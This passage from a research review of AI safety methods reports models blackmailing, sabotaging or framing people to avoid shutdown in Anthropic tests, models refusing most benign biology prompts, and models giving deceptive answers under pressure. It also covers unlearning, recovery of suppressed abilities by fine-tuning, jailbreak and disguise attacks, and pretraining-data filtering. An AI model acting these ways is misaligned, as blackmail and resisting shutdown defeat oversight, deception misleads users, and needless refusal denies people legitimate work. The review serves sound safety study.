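| Suslik and colleagues: RMU | 84% | 23% | 70% | 25% |
| Suslik and colleagues: new method | 84% | 29% | 35% | 25% |

In Guo's experiment, which used questions about dangerous knowledge, retraining almost completely undid RMU. The newer methods withstood retraining much better. The three experiments used different facts and different amounts of retraining, so the rows do not show which new method is best. Each team also chose the retraining used to test its own method, and a more determined attempt might recover more. Still, these results count against the strong claim that changes to a finished model can *only* hide its knowledge.

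Deeper erasure damages nearby knowledge, though. With Suslik's method, the Llama model's accuracy on topics similar to the erased one fell from 92% to 76%. After the researchers erased the concept of Valentine's Day, the model could still describe the scent of a rose, but it got stuck repeating itself when asked for a romantic film. The edits covered only English tokens, so they would not suppress the same concept in another language.

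Even a fact completely removed from a model may be easy to work out from what remains. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, give the example of Ron and Ginny Weasley in the Harry Potter books. A model that has forgotten they are siblings may still know that they have the same parents. The researchers' method searches the model for chains of facts that support the one it is meant to forget. It gives each fact a weight that rises with the model's confidence in it, then selects the set with the lowest total weight that breaks every chain.

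They tested this on models with 27 and 31 billion parameters, far larger than most in this field. Their main score runs from 0, if the supporting chains are as strong as before, to 1, if all of them are broken. On the larger model, one simple unlearning method scored 0.55 when it targeted only the facts to be forgotten. Erasing every supporting fact as well raised the score to 1, but the model's scores on neighbouring facts and general reasoning dropped to zero. The selective method scored 0.69 and preserved most of the model's performance on both. It worked less well with more target facts. On the 27-billion-parameter model, the average score fell from 0.99 with 50 target facts to 0.73 with 200. None of these tests involved retraining, so a high score means that a fact is hard to infer but doesn't show that it is hard to relearn.

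For dangerous knowledge, this is the same trade-off that filtering faces, because the supporting facts include ordinary science. Related knowledge also makes recovery harder to interpret. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026), a study of models that sort inputs into classes, found that a model can score 0% on a forgotten class and still have its ability fully restored. But restoration also worked well on models retrained as a comparison, apparently because they had kept general features from pretraining. Fast recovery can therefore result from these general features, and doesn't necessarily show that the model kept the specific knowledge it was meant to forget.

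### Deception features that came back

One small experiment suggests that a model might regain a capacity that a developer has removed. In *Cyclic Ablation*, Kapelko (2025) tried to remove deception, defined as giving a false answer when a prompt asks for one, from DistilGPT-2, a model with only 82 million parameters. Kapelko used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into simpler features, to find up to 50 features at a time that were more active on deceptive text than on truthful text. After disabling them, Kapelko trained the model for five rounds on deceptive statements, looked for deception features again and repeated the cycle ten times.

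The deception score dropped each time Kapelko disabled the features and recovered during the training that followed. Meanwhile the model got worse at predicting ordinary text, with its perplexity rising from 41.5 to 56.5. Kapelko concludes that deception is spread through the network and entangled with useful abilities.

That may be true, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The model was being trained on deceptive text, so it could simply have relearned the behaviour. And the score measured how internal features responded to deceptive text, not how often the model said false things. Most of the damage to the model's language appeared during the retraining, and repeated training on 1,000 narrow examples could have caused it even if no features had been disabled. As Kapelko acknowledges, a comparison that disabled random features would have made the evidence stronger.

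### When hiding is enough

People who defend masking can accept most of these findings, because masking doesn't have to be perfect to make misuse harder. In the experiments where a hidden ability came back, the researchers changed the model's weights or trained it further, which someone using a closed chatbot through a website can't do. That user can still try to get past the safeguards with clever prompts. This often works, but it takes time, may fail, and gives the developer a chance to notice and close the account.

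This defence is weaker if the developer lets customers fine-tune the model, and Yang, Kim and colleagues point out that OpenAI and others do. The developer still controls the fine-tuning service, so it can inspect the training data and test the model before the customer gets it. Training on harmless data can also weaken the suppression, so inspecting the data may not be enough, which makes the test more important.

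When a model's weights are open, restoring a suppressed ability may take skill and money, but only one person has to do it. That person can publish the altered copy, and everyone else can then use the ability for free. On a closed service, each new user has to get past the safeguards in place that day, and the developer will probably hear about any trick that becomes popular.

Masking is probably enough for harm that nobody is trying to cause. A shop that uses a chatbot to answer customers mainly needs it not to swear at them, and it matters little to the shop whether the toxic neurons are still there. Masking is also a reasonable answer to casual misuse where the model adds little. Someone who wants to insult a stranger can write the insult without help, so few people will go to much trouble to unlock a model for it.

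Weapons are a harder case, even for a closed model. In the illustrative arithmetic earlier, refusal did worse than removal once about 3% of harmful requests came from people who could defeat it. That share is likely to be higher for weapons, because people who want to build one will try harder than people who want a rude joke. A single success could also be catastrophic. The developer of a closed model might still rely on masking if it also monitors use closely and keeps the weights from being stolen. Masking alone is not a serious defence for an open model with dangerous knowledge.

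The forum moderator's case is at the other end of the scale, because one more convincing insult does limited damage. So if training can stop the model from writing hate speech while leaving its knowledge of abuse in place, hiding the ability may be better than removing it.

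## The case that a model must know harm to recognise it

People avoid giving offence partly because they know what offends. Someone who has never learned that a word is a slur may repeat it innocently, and probably won't object when someone else uses it. Some researchers think language models have the same problem. A model that has read very little abuse may write something abusive without representing it as abusive in its activations, and may also miss abuse that people write. If they are right, a model used to moderate a forum needs to have read plenty of hate speech and learned not to write it.

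In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for this partly from Lee and colleagues' finding that later training bypasses a model's toxic neurons but leaves them in place. Li and colleagues suggest that if later training can't remove a model's knowledge of toxicity, developers might do better to strengthen it, so that the model represents toxicity clearly enough for them to control it.

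### What filtering costs in detection

The main evidence on detection comes from an older paper, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models from scratch, each with 1.5 billion parameters, to see how the choice of training text affects a model. For the toxicity experiments they used two public collections: C4, which comes from a crawl of the web, and the Pile, which adds books, academic papers, code and other sources. An automated tool called Perspective scored each document from 0 (unlikely to be toxic) to 1 (very likely). The team removed every document above a threshold, trained a model on the rest, and repeated this with stricter thresholds. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the *least* toxic documents.

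The team measured detection by training each model further on labelled examples of offensive and inoffensive text, then testing it on new ones. All the models got the same further training, so any systematic gap between them had to come from pretraining. They measured toxic writing by giving the models prompts likely to provoke abuse and scoring the continuations, mostly with Perspective. The table shows the average relative changes for models trained on C4.

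| Documents removed | Share of C4 left | Detection | Toxic writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above 0.9 | 94.9% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| Scores below 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% |

On C4, the strictest filter halved the models' toxic writing and reduced their detection ability by about 5%. On the Pile, the same threshold reduced toxic writing by 31.1% and detection by 2.7%. These average detection losses are small, but the C4 loss fell mostly on two of the four test collections. Both came from DynaHate, which consists of adversarial examples designed to fool a detector, and their scores fell from 89.0 to 82.1 and from 84.2 to 75.6. On the other two, scores fell by less than two points out of about 91.

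A moderator faces people who disguise their abuse, so the larger losses are probably the relevant ones. But if the scores work roughly like detection rates, even the largest loss would add only about 9 misses per hundred items, compared with the 30 assumed in the earlier illustration.

The strictest filter also removed 39% of the text, and training on less text may make a model worse at everything. Longpre and colleagues' models did get slightly worse at answering general questions. But the loss of text can't fully explain the drop in detection, because filtering C4 for quality, which kept text resembling books and Wikipedia, removed more than half of the dataset and still improved detection a little. Removing books from the Pile, only about 7% of the text, lowered detection by 1.3% and toxic writing by 6.2%. Books contain more profanity and sexual material than most of the Pile, so this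 fits the idea that models learn to detect toxic language partly by training on it.

The case for the inverse filter is weaker. Longpre and colleagues recommend it for building detectors because the model trained with it had the best detection scores. But they trained each model only once, and they report two sets of scores for unfiltered C4 that differ by up to 1.9 points on the same test. The inverse filter's gains ranged from 0.3 to 2.0 points, so they could be mostly chance. The losses on the adversarial examples are too large to be mostly chance.

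An earlier experiment at DeepMind found a similar drawback. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) filtered C4 so strictly that only 22% of the documents remained. They trained a model on those documents and built a toxicity classifier on its internal representations. The classifier's F1 score, which combines how many toxic texts it catches with how often the texts it flags are toxic, was 0.73. This was 0.05 lower than the score of a classifier built on the unfiltered model.

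### Entangled features

Li and colleagues think filtering also makes toxicity harder to control, because of how networks store concepts. A network often represents a feature, such as the toxicity of a text, as a direction in its activations. It usually has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so some of the directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure this overlap by comparing a feature's direction with all the others and keeping the closest match:

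entanglement of feature *i* = the largest |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| for any other feature *j*

Each *v* has length 1, so the dot product of two of them is the cosine of the angle between them. A feature scores 0 if its direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. The measure ignores the sign because two features that point in opposite directions also can't be changed separately.

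The researchers used a toy network with only four dimensions to test how entanglement depends on training data. The network had to learn 12 short repeating sequences, four from each of three sources. Some overlap was unavoidable, because with *N* features in *M* dimensions, at least one feature must have an entanglement of √((*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1)*M*)) or more, which is 0.43 here. The typical value was around 0.8. The researchers made one source rarer than the others and trained the network ten times on each mixture. When that source was very rare, its sequences were more entangled than the rest, but their entanglement fell sharply towards the average as its share of the data grew.

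A language model that has read little abuse may represent toxicity in almost the same direction as a more common concept. This overlap causes side effects in activation steering, where a developer shifts a model's activations along a chosen direction as it generates text. Suppose the developer pushes the activations 10 units away from toxicity. If the nearest other feature has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with toxicity, the push also moves the activations 8 units away from that feature, which may represent something useful, such as slang or politics. With a cosine similarity of 0.2, the side effect is only 2 units. The less toxicity overlaps with other features, the harder the developer can push before the model's other abilities suffer.

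### Models trained on 4chan

To test this on language models, Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They used the same amount of C4 for every model and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content, to make up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the training data. They trained two models on each mixture.

As the share of 4chan data in training rose, the models got better at identifying whether a text was toxic. Li and colleagues also fitted linear probes to the models' attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. They used 8,960 texts from ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups. The probes were more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the one with none, but only by about one percentage point on average. The gain was more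 noticeable among the heads with the most accurate probes, which are the ones that matter for steering because a developer can leave the others alone.

The team steered the 30 chosen heads in each model away from toxicity, at three strengths. The next table compares the clean model with the one whose training data was 10% 4chan. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and the prompts come from ToxiGen and from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to produce abusive completions. Loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so a higher number means more damage.

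| Steering | ToxiGen: clean | ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: clean | RealToxicityPrompts: 10% 4chan | Loss: clean | Loss: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model without steering, but less toxic at every steering strength. The benefit peaked at 10% 4chan data. Above that, the steered models became more toxic again, though they stayed less toxic than the steered clean model.

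Comparing the models at the same steering strength favours the 4chan model, however, because medium and strong steering damaged it more. Comparing them at a similar loss is fairer. On the ToxiGen prompts, the 4chan model still does much better. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and it was damaged much less. On RealToxicityPrompts, its advantage mostly disappears at higher strengths. The 4chan model scored 14.3 at a loss of 2.85, and the clean model scored 13.3 at a loss of 2.88.

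The results with DPO, the common training method that Lee and colleagues studied, may matter more. After DPO, the clean model scored 38.9 on ToxiGen and 29.7 on RealToxicityPrompts, while the model with 10% 4chan data scored 27.5 and 13.0, with almost the same loss. The benefit was much smaller with ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, at less than two points on ToxiGen. Li and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 harmful requests, using an automated method that searches for wording that gets past a model's defences. With strong steering, the attack succeeded 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model and 46% on the clean one, but this difference of 15 requests could easily be chance.

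The experiment also had no comparison model trained on the same amount of harmless forum posts. Besides being more toxic than C4, 4chan has more slang, jokes and arguments between strangers, and the models that read it also read more text overall. Some of the benefit may therefore come from reading casual conversation, which a developer could supply without the abuse. The researchers' explanation is plausible, but they measured entanglement directly only in the toy network.

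A developer who follows this advice also depends on the later training or steering staying in place. Anyone who switches the steering off gets a model more toxic than one trained on clean data. As with masking, that may be an acceptable risk for insults but not for knowledge about weapons.

### What the filters delete by mistake

Toxicity filters also remove a lot of harmless text, much of it by or about minorities. Welbl and colleagues measured the effect using their models' losses. Their unfiltered model predicted sentences about actresses and male actors equally well. Filtering made it worse at both, but more so for actresses. The unfiltered model had been better at predicting text about Hispanic Americans than European Americans, yet filtering hurt its performance on Hispanic Americans most. Filtering also widened an existing performance gap between tweets in African-American English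 and tweets in the English that white Americans typically use.

A model trained on such data could have trouble telling abuse from harmless text that resembles it. If the filter deletes ordinary posts in which gay people describe their own lives, the model has fewer chances to learn how these differ from attacks on gay people. Welbl and colleagues did not test this directly, but they found that the scoring tool, Perspective, has trouble with the same distinction. Among the outputs of their most strictly filtered model that Perspective rated as probably toxic, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Human readers judged most of the detoxified models' highest-scoring outputs harmless.

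Developers still filter this way. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing "not safe for work" content from a new model's pretraining data. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four filters that developers have commonly used and found that the problem persists. Among web sentences that at least one of the filters had flagged, a blocklist of sexual vocabulary caught 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender (non-transgender) people. It also caught sentences about women more often than sentences about men. A list of slurs caught sentences that mentioned transgender people slightly less often than those that mentioned cisgender people, because it contained no slurs against transgender people. The filters also missed a lot of explicit hate speech.

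Two annotators read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. That figure probably overstates the error rate, since the researchers chose many of the sentences because the automated systems disagreed on them. Such mistakes can happen because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, whether a text is harmful depends on its context, and a blocklist matches only words.

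Some of the loss in detection that Longpre and colleagues measured may come from the harmless text that their filter removed along with the toxic text, which weakens the evidence that models need to read abuse to recognise it. A more accurate filter might reduce detection less, as might rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it.

### Larger models and other harms

The models in these experiments had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and Li's models scored only 31% to 33% on a general knowledge test where guessing would score 25%. A large modern model is trained on far more text, so even a good filter would probably leave it many examples of abuse to learn from. However, Rathi and Radford's medical filters worked better on larger models. Nobody appears to have repeated Longpre's or Li's experiment on a large current model.

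Rathi and Radford tested a version of the argument in 2026. They trained their largest models, filtered and unfiltered, to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. If a model had to know a subject to respond to it properly, the filtered models should have done worse. But removing individual medical tokens from the training data produced a model that refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained without whole medical documents did badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

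Rathi and Radford argue that their result doesn't contradict the work on toxicity. A model can recognise a whole missing subject because it is unfamiliar, but toxic text is mostly made of familiar words. Their result refutes the general claim that a model must know a subject to decline questions about it, but it is little help to a moderator, who has to judge individual cases.

Some evidence also suggests that models can produce kinds of harmful content that were absent from their training data. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), an image generator trained without any unsafe pictures still produced unsafe images 16.6% of the time, apparently by combining elements that were harmless separately. Further training on exclusively safe pictures raised the rate to 25.3%, a bigger increase than in comparable models whose original training data included some unsafe pictures. These results fit the idea that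 a model can cause harm without recognising it. But they don't show that exposure to harmful material prevents such harm, because generators trained on more unsafe pictures also tended to produce more unsafe images.

### Leaving detection to a separate classifier

A developer can accept that recognising abuse requires knowledge of it and still keep that knowledge out of the main model. A separate classifier, trained on many examples of abuse, could check users' messages and the model's answers. It only has to output a score, so it doesn't need the ability to write a convincing insult.

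Welbl and colleagues trained a small classifier on labelled online comments and used it to filter a language model's outputs. The model produced up to four continuations of each prompt, and they kept the first one that the classifier rated as almost certainly harmless, or the one it rated least toxic if none passed. They repeated this 25 times for each prompt and counted how often at least one result was toxic. For toxic prompts, this happened 87% of the time with the unfiltered model, 41% after strict filtering of the training data, and 31% with the classifier alone, which didn't require retraining the model. With both, it was 8%.

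This reply is strong when the task is to attach a label or block an answer. If a classifier can detect harm, it matters much less that the main model loses a few points in its own detection. The reply also suits developers of closed models, who can ensure that every answer passes through the classifier. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the classifier out, though a filtered model would still produce less abuse than an unfiltered one.

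Rathi and Radford point out that a good classifier needs a model that already represents the subject well. They could use labels from much more capable models in their experiments, but the developer of the most capable model may have no stronger model to get labels from. Classifiers can also repeat the filters' mistakes. Stranisci and colleagues tested three guardrails, which are models that check text for harm while a chatbot is in use. All three flagged sentences about transgender people and women more often than sentences about cisgender people and men. Two of them agreed moderately with the crude list of sexual vocabulary. If a filter removes harmless text about a group and the guardrail flags the same sort of text, the guardrail can't correct the error.

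For the forum, a separate classifier could do most of the labelling, with people checking the doubtful cases. It would help much less with explaining which rule a post breaks, or with removing the abuse while keeping the post's point, because the model that does the writing has to work out which words are abusive and why. A classifier could reject bad rewrites until one passes, but a model that doesn't understand the insult might need many attempts and could end up removing the point too.

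## Training a model to tell harmful cases from harmless ones

A forum that needs its model to explain decisions and rewrite abusive posts can't leave all the judgement to a separate classifier. The main alternative to removing the model's knowledge of abuse is to keep that knowledge and train the model to tell harmful cases from harmless ones with it.

### Refusal as a threshold

Signal detection theory describes what this training has to achieve. Engineers and psychologists developed it in the mid-twentieth century for problems such as spotting aircraft on a noisy radar screen. Suppose a model gives each request a score for how harmful it looks and refuses everything above a threshold. Harmful requests score higher on average, but the two groups overlap, because a crime novelist's question can look worse than a poisoner's. In the simplest version, the scores in each group follow a bell curve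 with a standard deviation of 1. Harmless requests average 0 and harmful ones average *s*, the separation. If the threshold is *t*, then:

share of harmful requests refused = Φ(*s* − *t*)

share of harmless requests refused = Φ(−*t*)

Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

| Separation | Threshold | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
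| 1 | −0.28 | 90% | 61% |
| 1 | 1.72 | 24% | 4% |
| 3 | 1.72 | 90% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 99% | 25% |

With a separation of 1, a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests also refuses 61% of harmless ones. The developer can raise the threshold until the model refuses only 4% of harmless requests, but then about three quarters of the harmful ones get through. With a separation of 3, the model can refuse 90% of harmful requests and only 4% of harmless ones.

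Blunt suppression, such as training a model to refuse anything on a subject, mostly lowers its threshold for refusing. Discrimination training is meant to widen the separation between how the model rates harmful and harmless requests. Either can produce a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests, so testers also need the refusal rate for harmless requests. They can then estimate the separation by applying the inverse of Φ, the standard normal cumulative distribution function, to each rate and subtracting the result for harmless requests from the result for harmful ones.

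The separation also affects how much refusing is worthwhile. The threshold with the lowest total cost is

*t* = *s*/2 + ln(*k*)/*s*

where *k* is the number of harmless requests for each harmful one, multiplied by the cost of a needless refusal and divided by the cost of answering a harmful request. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful, and answering it does as much damage as 100 needless refusals, so *k* is about 10. With a separation of 3, the best threshold is about 2.3, and the model refuses 77% of harmful requests. With a separation of 1, the best threshold is 2.8, and it refuses only 4% of them. On these invented numbers, a model that discriminates poorly should answer almost everything. Its developer would then have to improve its discrimination or remove the dangerous capacity.

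### How often models refuse harmless requests

A single refusal rate can be misleading if it combines harmful and harmless requests. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested several models on biological research prompts, 12 of which were benign, with five trials of each. Claude Opus 4.7 refused in 91.7% of the benign trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 41.7%. Across all 180 trials, Opus refused 97.2% of the time and Sonnet 80.6%. These totals imply that both models refused in all 120 trials that were not benign, so the difference between their overall rates came entirely from harmless requests. Ranking the models by overall refusal rate would still make Opus look safer.

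The same test shows that reframing the prompts can easily move a model's threshold for refusing. Amazon Nova Pro refused in 0.6% of all trials under the standard framing, but in 86.7% under another. One third of the trials used benign prompts, so it must have refused in at least 60% of those under the second framing. Twelve benign prompts are too few to estimate how often these models refuse biologists in general, and Anthropic has since released newer models. Even so, refusing nine in ten harmless requests is a serious failure for a research tool.

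Refusals can also make a model look good on tests of harm. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared eight model releases and put refusals in the least harmful category of its scale. The Claude models refused most often, which contributed to their low harm scores. The newer GPT and Claude models refused much less often than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused slightly more often.

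One remedy is to limit needless refusals before comparing methods. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) counts a method as usable only if the model refuses no more than 10% of harmless prompts. It compares methods across six models and 30 combinations of model and type of harm. In several combinations, two rival methods made models refuse more harmful prompts, but only by exceeding the limit, and lowering the threshold for refusal would have the same effect. The paper's own method stayed within the limit in most combinations.

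### The task and its object

A developer can widen the separation by training on pairs of prompts that are nearly identical except that one is harmful. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, a follow-up to Jain's work on wrappers, explain why this is harder than it looks. They divide a request into a task and its object. "Design a bomb" is unsafe, but "design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs" are both safe, so a model can't judge whether a request is safe from the task or the object alone.

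Suppose a model is tested on four requests: to design a bomb, to design a cycle, to tell the history of bombs and to tell the history of cycles. A model that refuses everything about bombs, or one that refuses to design anything, gets three of the four right. Training on obviously harmful and obviously harmless requests gives a model little reason to learn anything better than such a rule. Matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests expose the mistake, especially if the tester gives credit only when the model handles both correctly. The model that refuses everything about bombs then passes the pair of design requests but fails the pair of requests about bombs.

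To see what safety training does inside a network, the researchers built an artificial language in which some symbols stood for tasks and others for objects. They trained a small model to follow instructions in it, then to give an empty answer whenever the combination was unsafe. They used three methods: copying good answers, DPO and unlearning. For each input *x* they compared two distances:

τ(*x*) = distance from *x* to the average unsafe input − distance from *x* to the average safe input

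Both distances are between activations, so τ should be positive for safe inputs and negative for unsafe ones. All three methods split the inputs into two clusters, and the gap between them was wider with DPO and unlearning than with copying. The researchers found similar clusters when they gave ordinary English instructions to Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

The training changed the weights only slightly, and the change affected almost nothing but unsafe inputs. It added to their activations a component that the original weights could hardly produce, and this set them apart from safe inputs. When the researchers made the change larger than training had, the model trained by copying became more resistant to attack without performing worse on safe inputs. In signal detection terms, this widened the separation between safe and unsafe inputs, whereas lowering the threshold would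 have made the model refuse more safe inputs too.

Attacks worked when they gave an unsafe input activations resembling those of safe inputs, because the protective change then barely affected it. Against one version of DPO, the most effective disguise succeeded 97.2% of the time, and asking for a safe task and an unsafe one together succeeded 31.5% of the time. Even a wide separation between ordinary harmful and harmless requests can therefore fail against someone who chooses the wording. In the earlier example with a separation of 3, a disguise that lowers a harmful request's score by 2 cuts the refusal rate from 90% to 24%.

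### Teaching the difference during pretraining

Most safety training comes after a model has been pretrained on web text. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to tell harmful cases from harmless ones during pretraining, scoring web pages for harm from 0 to 5 and treating them differently according to the score. The models had 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 600 billion tokens.

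Another model rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3, keeping the facts and explaining the danger. One original page showed a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota, with little more than a caption. The rewrite is a conversation in which a parent tells a child what lynching was and why people did it. Pages that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other declines and explains why. The team also turned these dialogues into articles about the ethics of the subject.

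Finally, they inserted a special tag at 5% of the positions in harmful text and never in safe text, so that the model would learn to predict the tag when a passage was harmful. The developer can use these predictions while the model is writing. At each step, the software estimates how likely the tag is to follow each of several possible continuations, and discards the half with the highest estimates.

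After pretraining, all the models received the same training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. They then answered almost no harmful requests, so they looked equally safe. The researchers next trained them on harmless school mathematics problems and tested them again. The table shows how the results changed as the researchers added each kind of data to the safest web pages.

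| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| With ethics articles added | 20.0% |
| With harmfulness tags added | about 8% |

Filtering alone made the result slightly worse. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen harmful patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them, which fits the evidence from Longpre and Li on toxic text. But the test measures how often a model complies with a request, and a filtered model may comply and give a useless answer. The result therefore doesn't conflict with O'Brien's finding that filtering kept facts about biological threats out of a model, because O'Brien measured capacity rather than the tendency to comply.

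Adding the ethics articles lowered the success rate by 5.1 points, compared with 8.5 for the refusal dialogues, although the paper describes the articles as the largest gain. The tags made a larger difference than either, and their timing mattered. When the team introduced them only in the later instruction training, the success rate after the mathematics training was about 30%.

A lower success rate could mean that a model refuses more of everything. To check for this, Maini and colleagues gave the models 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects. They report that the safety-trained model was at least as helpful on these, although they mention a modest downside from over-refusal in their introduction. The gap between how the model treats harmful and harmless requests probably did widen, though we can't tell from such a small model how much a large one would gain.

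### When to introduce harmful material

Some of the same researchers then tested when this training should begin (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*). They trained models on safe text and added the rewritten pages, refusals and tags from the start, after 20% of pretraining, after 60%, or never. The model that read only safe text was the least safe straight after pretraining and answered only 6.0% of trivia questions, compared with 12.7% for the model that had the added material from the start. The experiment used the same data and model size as Maini's, so it supports that result but does not independently replicate it.

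Sam and colleagues measured separation inside the models by fitting linear probes to tell safe web text from harmful text. They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random harmful text above a random harmless one, which doesn't depend on a threshold. In the simple model above, the AUC equals Φ(*s*/√2), or 76% for a separation of 1 and 98% for a separation of 3. The probes worked better when the added material began earlier, especially when that material included tags.

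But the models with the clearest internal separation didn't always behave best. With ordinary text generation, the safest models immediately after pretraining were those that started the added material 20% or 60% of the way through. Starting from the beginning was best when the software used the tags to discard risky continuations. A model can therefore represent the distinction in its activations without using it well in its answers.

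An early start slightly reduced refusals of harmless requests with ordinary generation. With the tag-based method it slightly increased them, although the answers the model did give were more helpful. Models with an early start were also trained on more of the added material, so timing was not the only difference. But more of this material did not always make a model safer, which suggests that timing had some effect of its own.

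### Training on reasons

A model may learn more from an explanation of why an action is wrong than from an example of someone avoiding it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested this on a model's own conduct in *Teaching Claude Why*. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations that gave it an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. In one, an employee who is about to shut the model down is having an affair, and the model can threaten to reveal it. Across the three situations, the model misbehaved 22% of the time.

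The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar situations in which an AI resisted temptation. Every example showed the right action, but misbehaviour fell only to 15%. They then generated new answers after instructing the model to think carefully about ethics, and removed that instruction before training on them. These answers discussed the values at stake more often, and training on them reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. A larger set of about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

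Another set of examples did as well with only 3 million tokens, even though it looked much less like the test. In these conversations a *user* faces the dilemma, and the model gives advice. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants the model to behave and why. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without the rewriting, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time.

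Training on advice also helped more in situations far from the training data. On a broader automated audit, the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misbehaviour, ahead of models trained on situations like those in the test. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on such situations. It hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

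This is good evidence that training on well-reasoned answers can generalise further than training on correct actions. It is weaker evidence that the model understands the reasons, since the well-reasoned answers also differed in quality and detail. Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why their methods work, and they tested mostly Anthropic's small and mid-sized models. A model could also misbehave less because it has become generally more cautious. Testing it on harmless situations that closely resemble the temptations would help distinguish caution from better judgement.

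Other training material has generalised much less well. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described an experiment on a model similar in size to o4-mini. Between pretraining and reasoning training, one version was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose the right action, including an account of why they avoided the alternative. Another version was trained on documents about AIs that chose the wrong action, and a third skipped this stage. The first version did best on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, and the second did worst. In more realistic conversations, the first two performed about equally well, and both did at least as well as the third. On tests where the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

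OpenAI suggests that reading about misconduct of either kind may help a model notice it, which could make good conduct easier to learn. That would fit the view that models need to know about harm, but the experiment didn't test this explanation. The experiment also left out ordinary safety training, whereas Anthropic followed its documents with examples of good conduct. The two results are therefore compatible, and together they show that giving a model written reasons is not always enough.

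Seven months after Anthropic reported encouraging results on advice, its researcher Lindsey (2026) warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A good written explanation may therefore reveal less about how the model reached its decision.

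### Deception and context blindness

Deception is a useful test of whether a model can tell harmful cases from harmless ones, because whether an answer is harmful depends on the situation. A model may have learned where Concorde was assembled, yet agree with a user's wrong guess because its operator has told it to keep the user happy. Erasing the fact from the model would make things worse. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, instead tried to stop such pressure from producing false answers.

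The researchers asked two models with 32 billion parameters the same questions with and without pressure. They kept the cases in which a model answered truthfully without pressure and falsely under it, so each case was a matched pair of the model's own answers. They used these pairs to compare several kinds of training.

Suppression made the deceptive answer less likely without specifying what should replace it. A second method trained the model to give its neutral answer, and the reasoning behind it, even under pressure. The researchers' own method, PACT, added a short passage to that reasoning in which the model notes the pressure and decides not to let it change the answer. PACT also trained the model on harmless uses of an operator's instructions, such as playing a character or keeping a secret. The next table gives the results for QwQ and a version of DeepSeek's R1.

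| Training | Deceptive answers: R1 | Deceptive answers: QwQ | Secrets kept, of 30: R1 | Secrets kept, of 30: QwQ | Instructions followed: R1 | Instructions followed: QwQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 66.6% | 28 | 27 | 82.4% | 94.2% |
| Suppression | 25.0% | 2.5% | 25 | 18 | 82.6% | 96.6% |
| Copying neutral answers | 2.5% | 0.7% | 2 | 2 | 54.8% | 74.8% |
| PACT | 2.5% | 1.0% | 25 | 28 | 81.4% | 93.6% |

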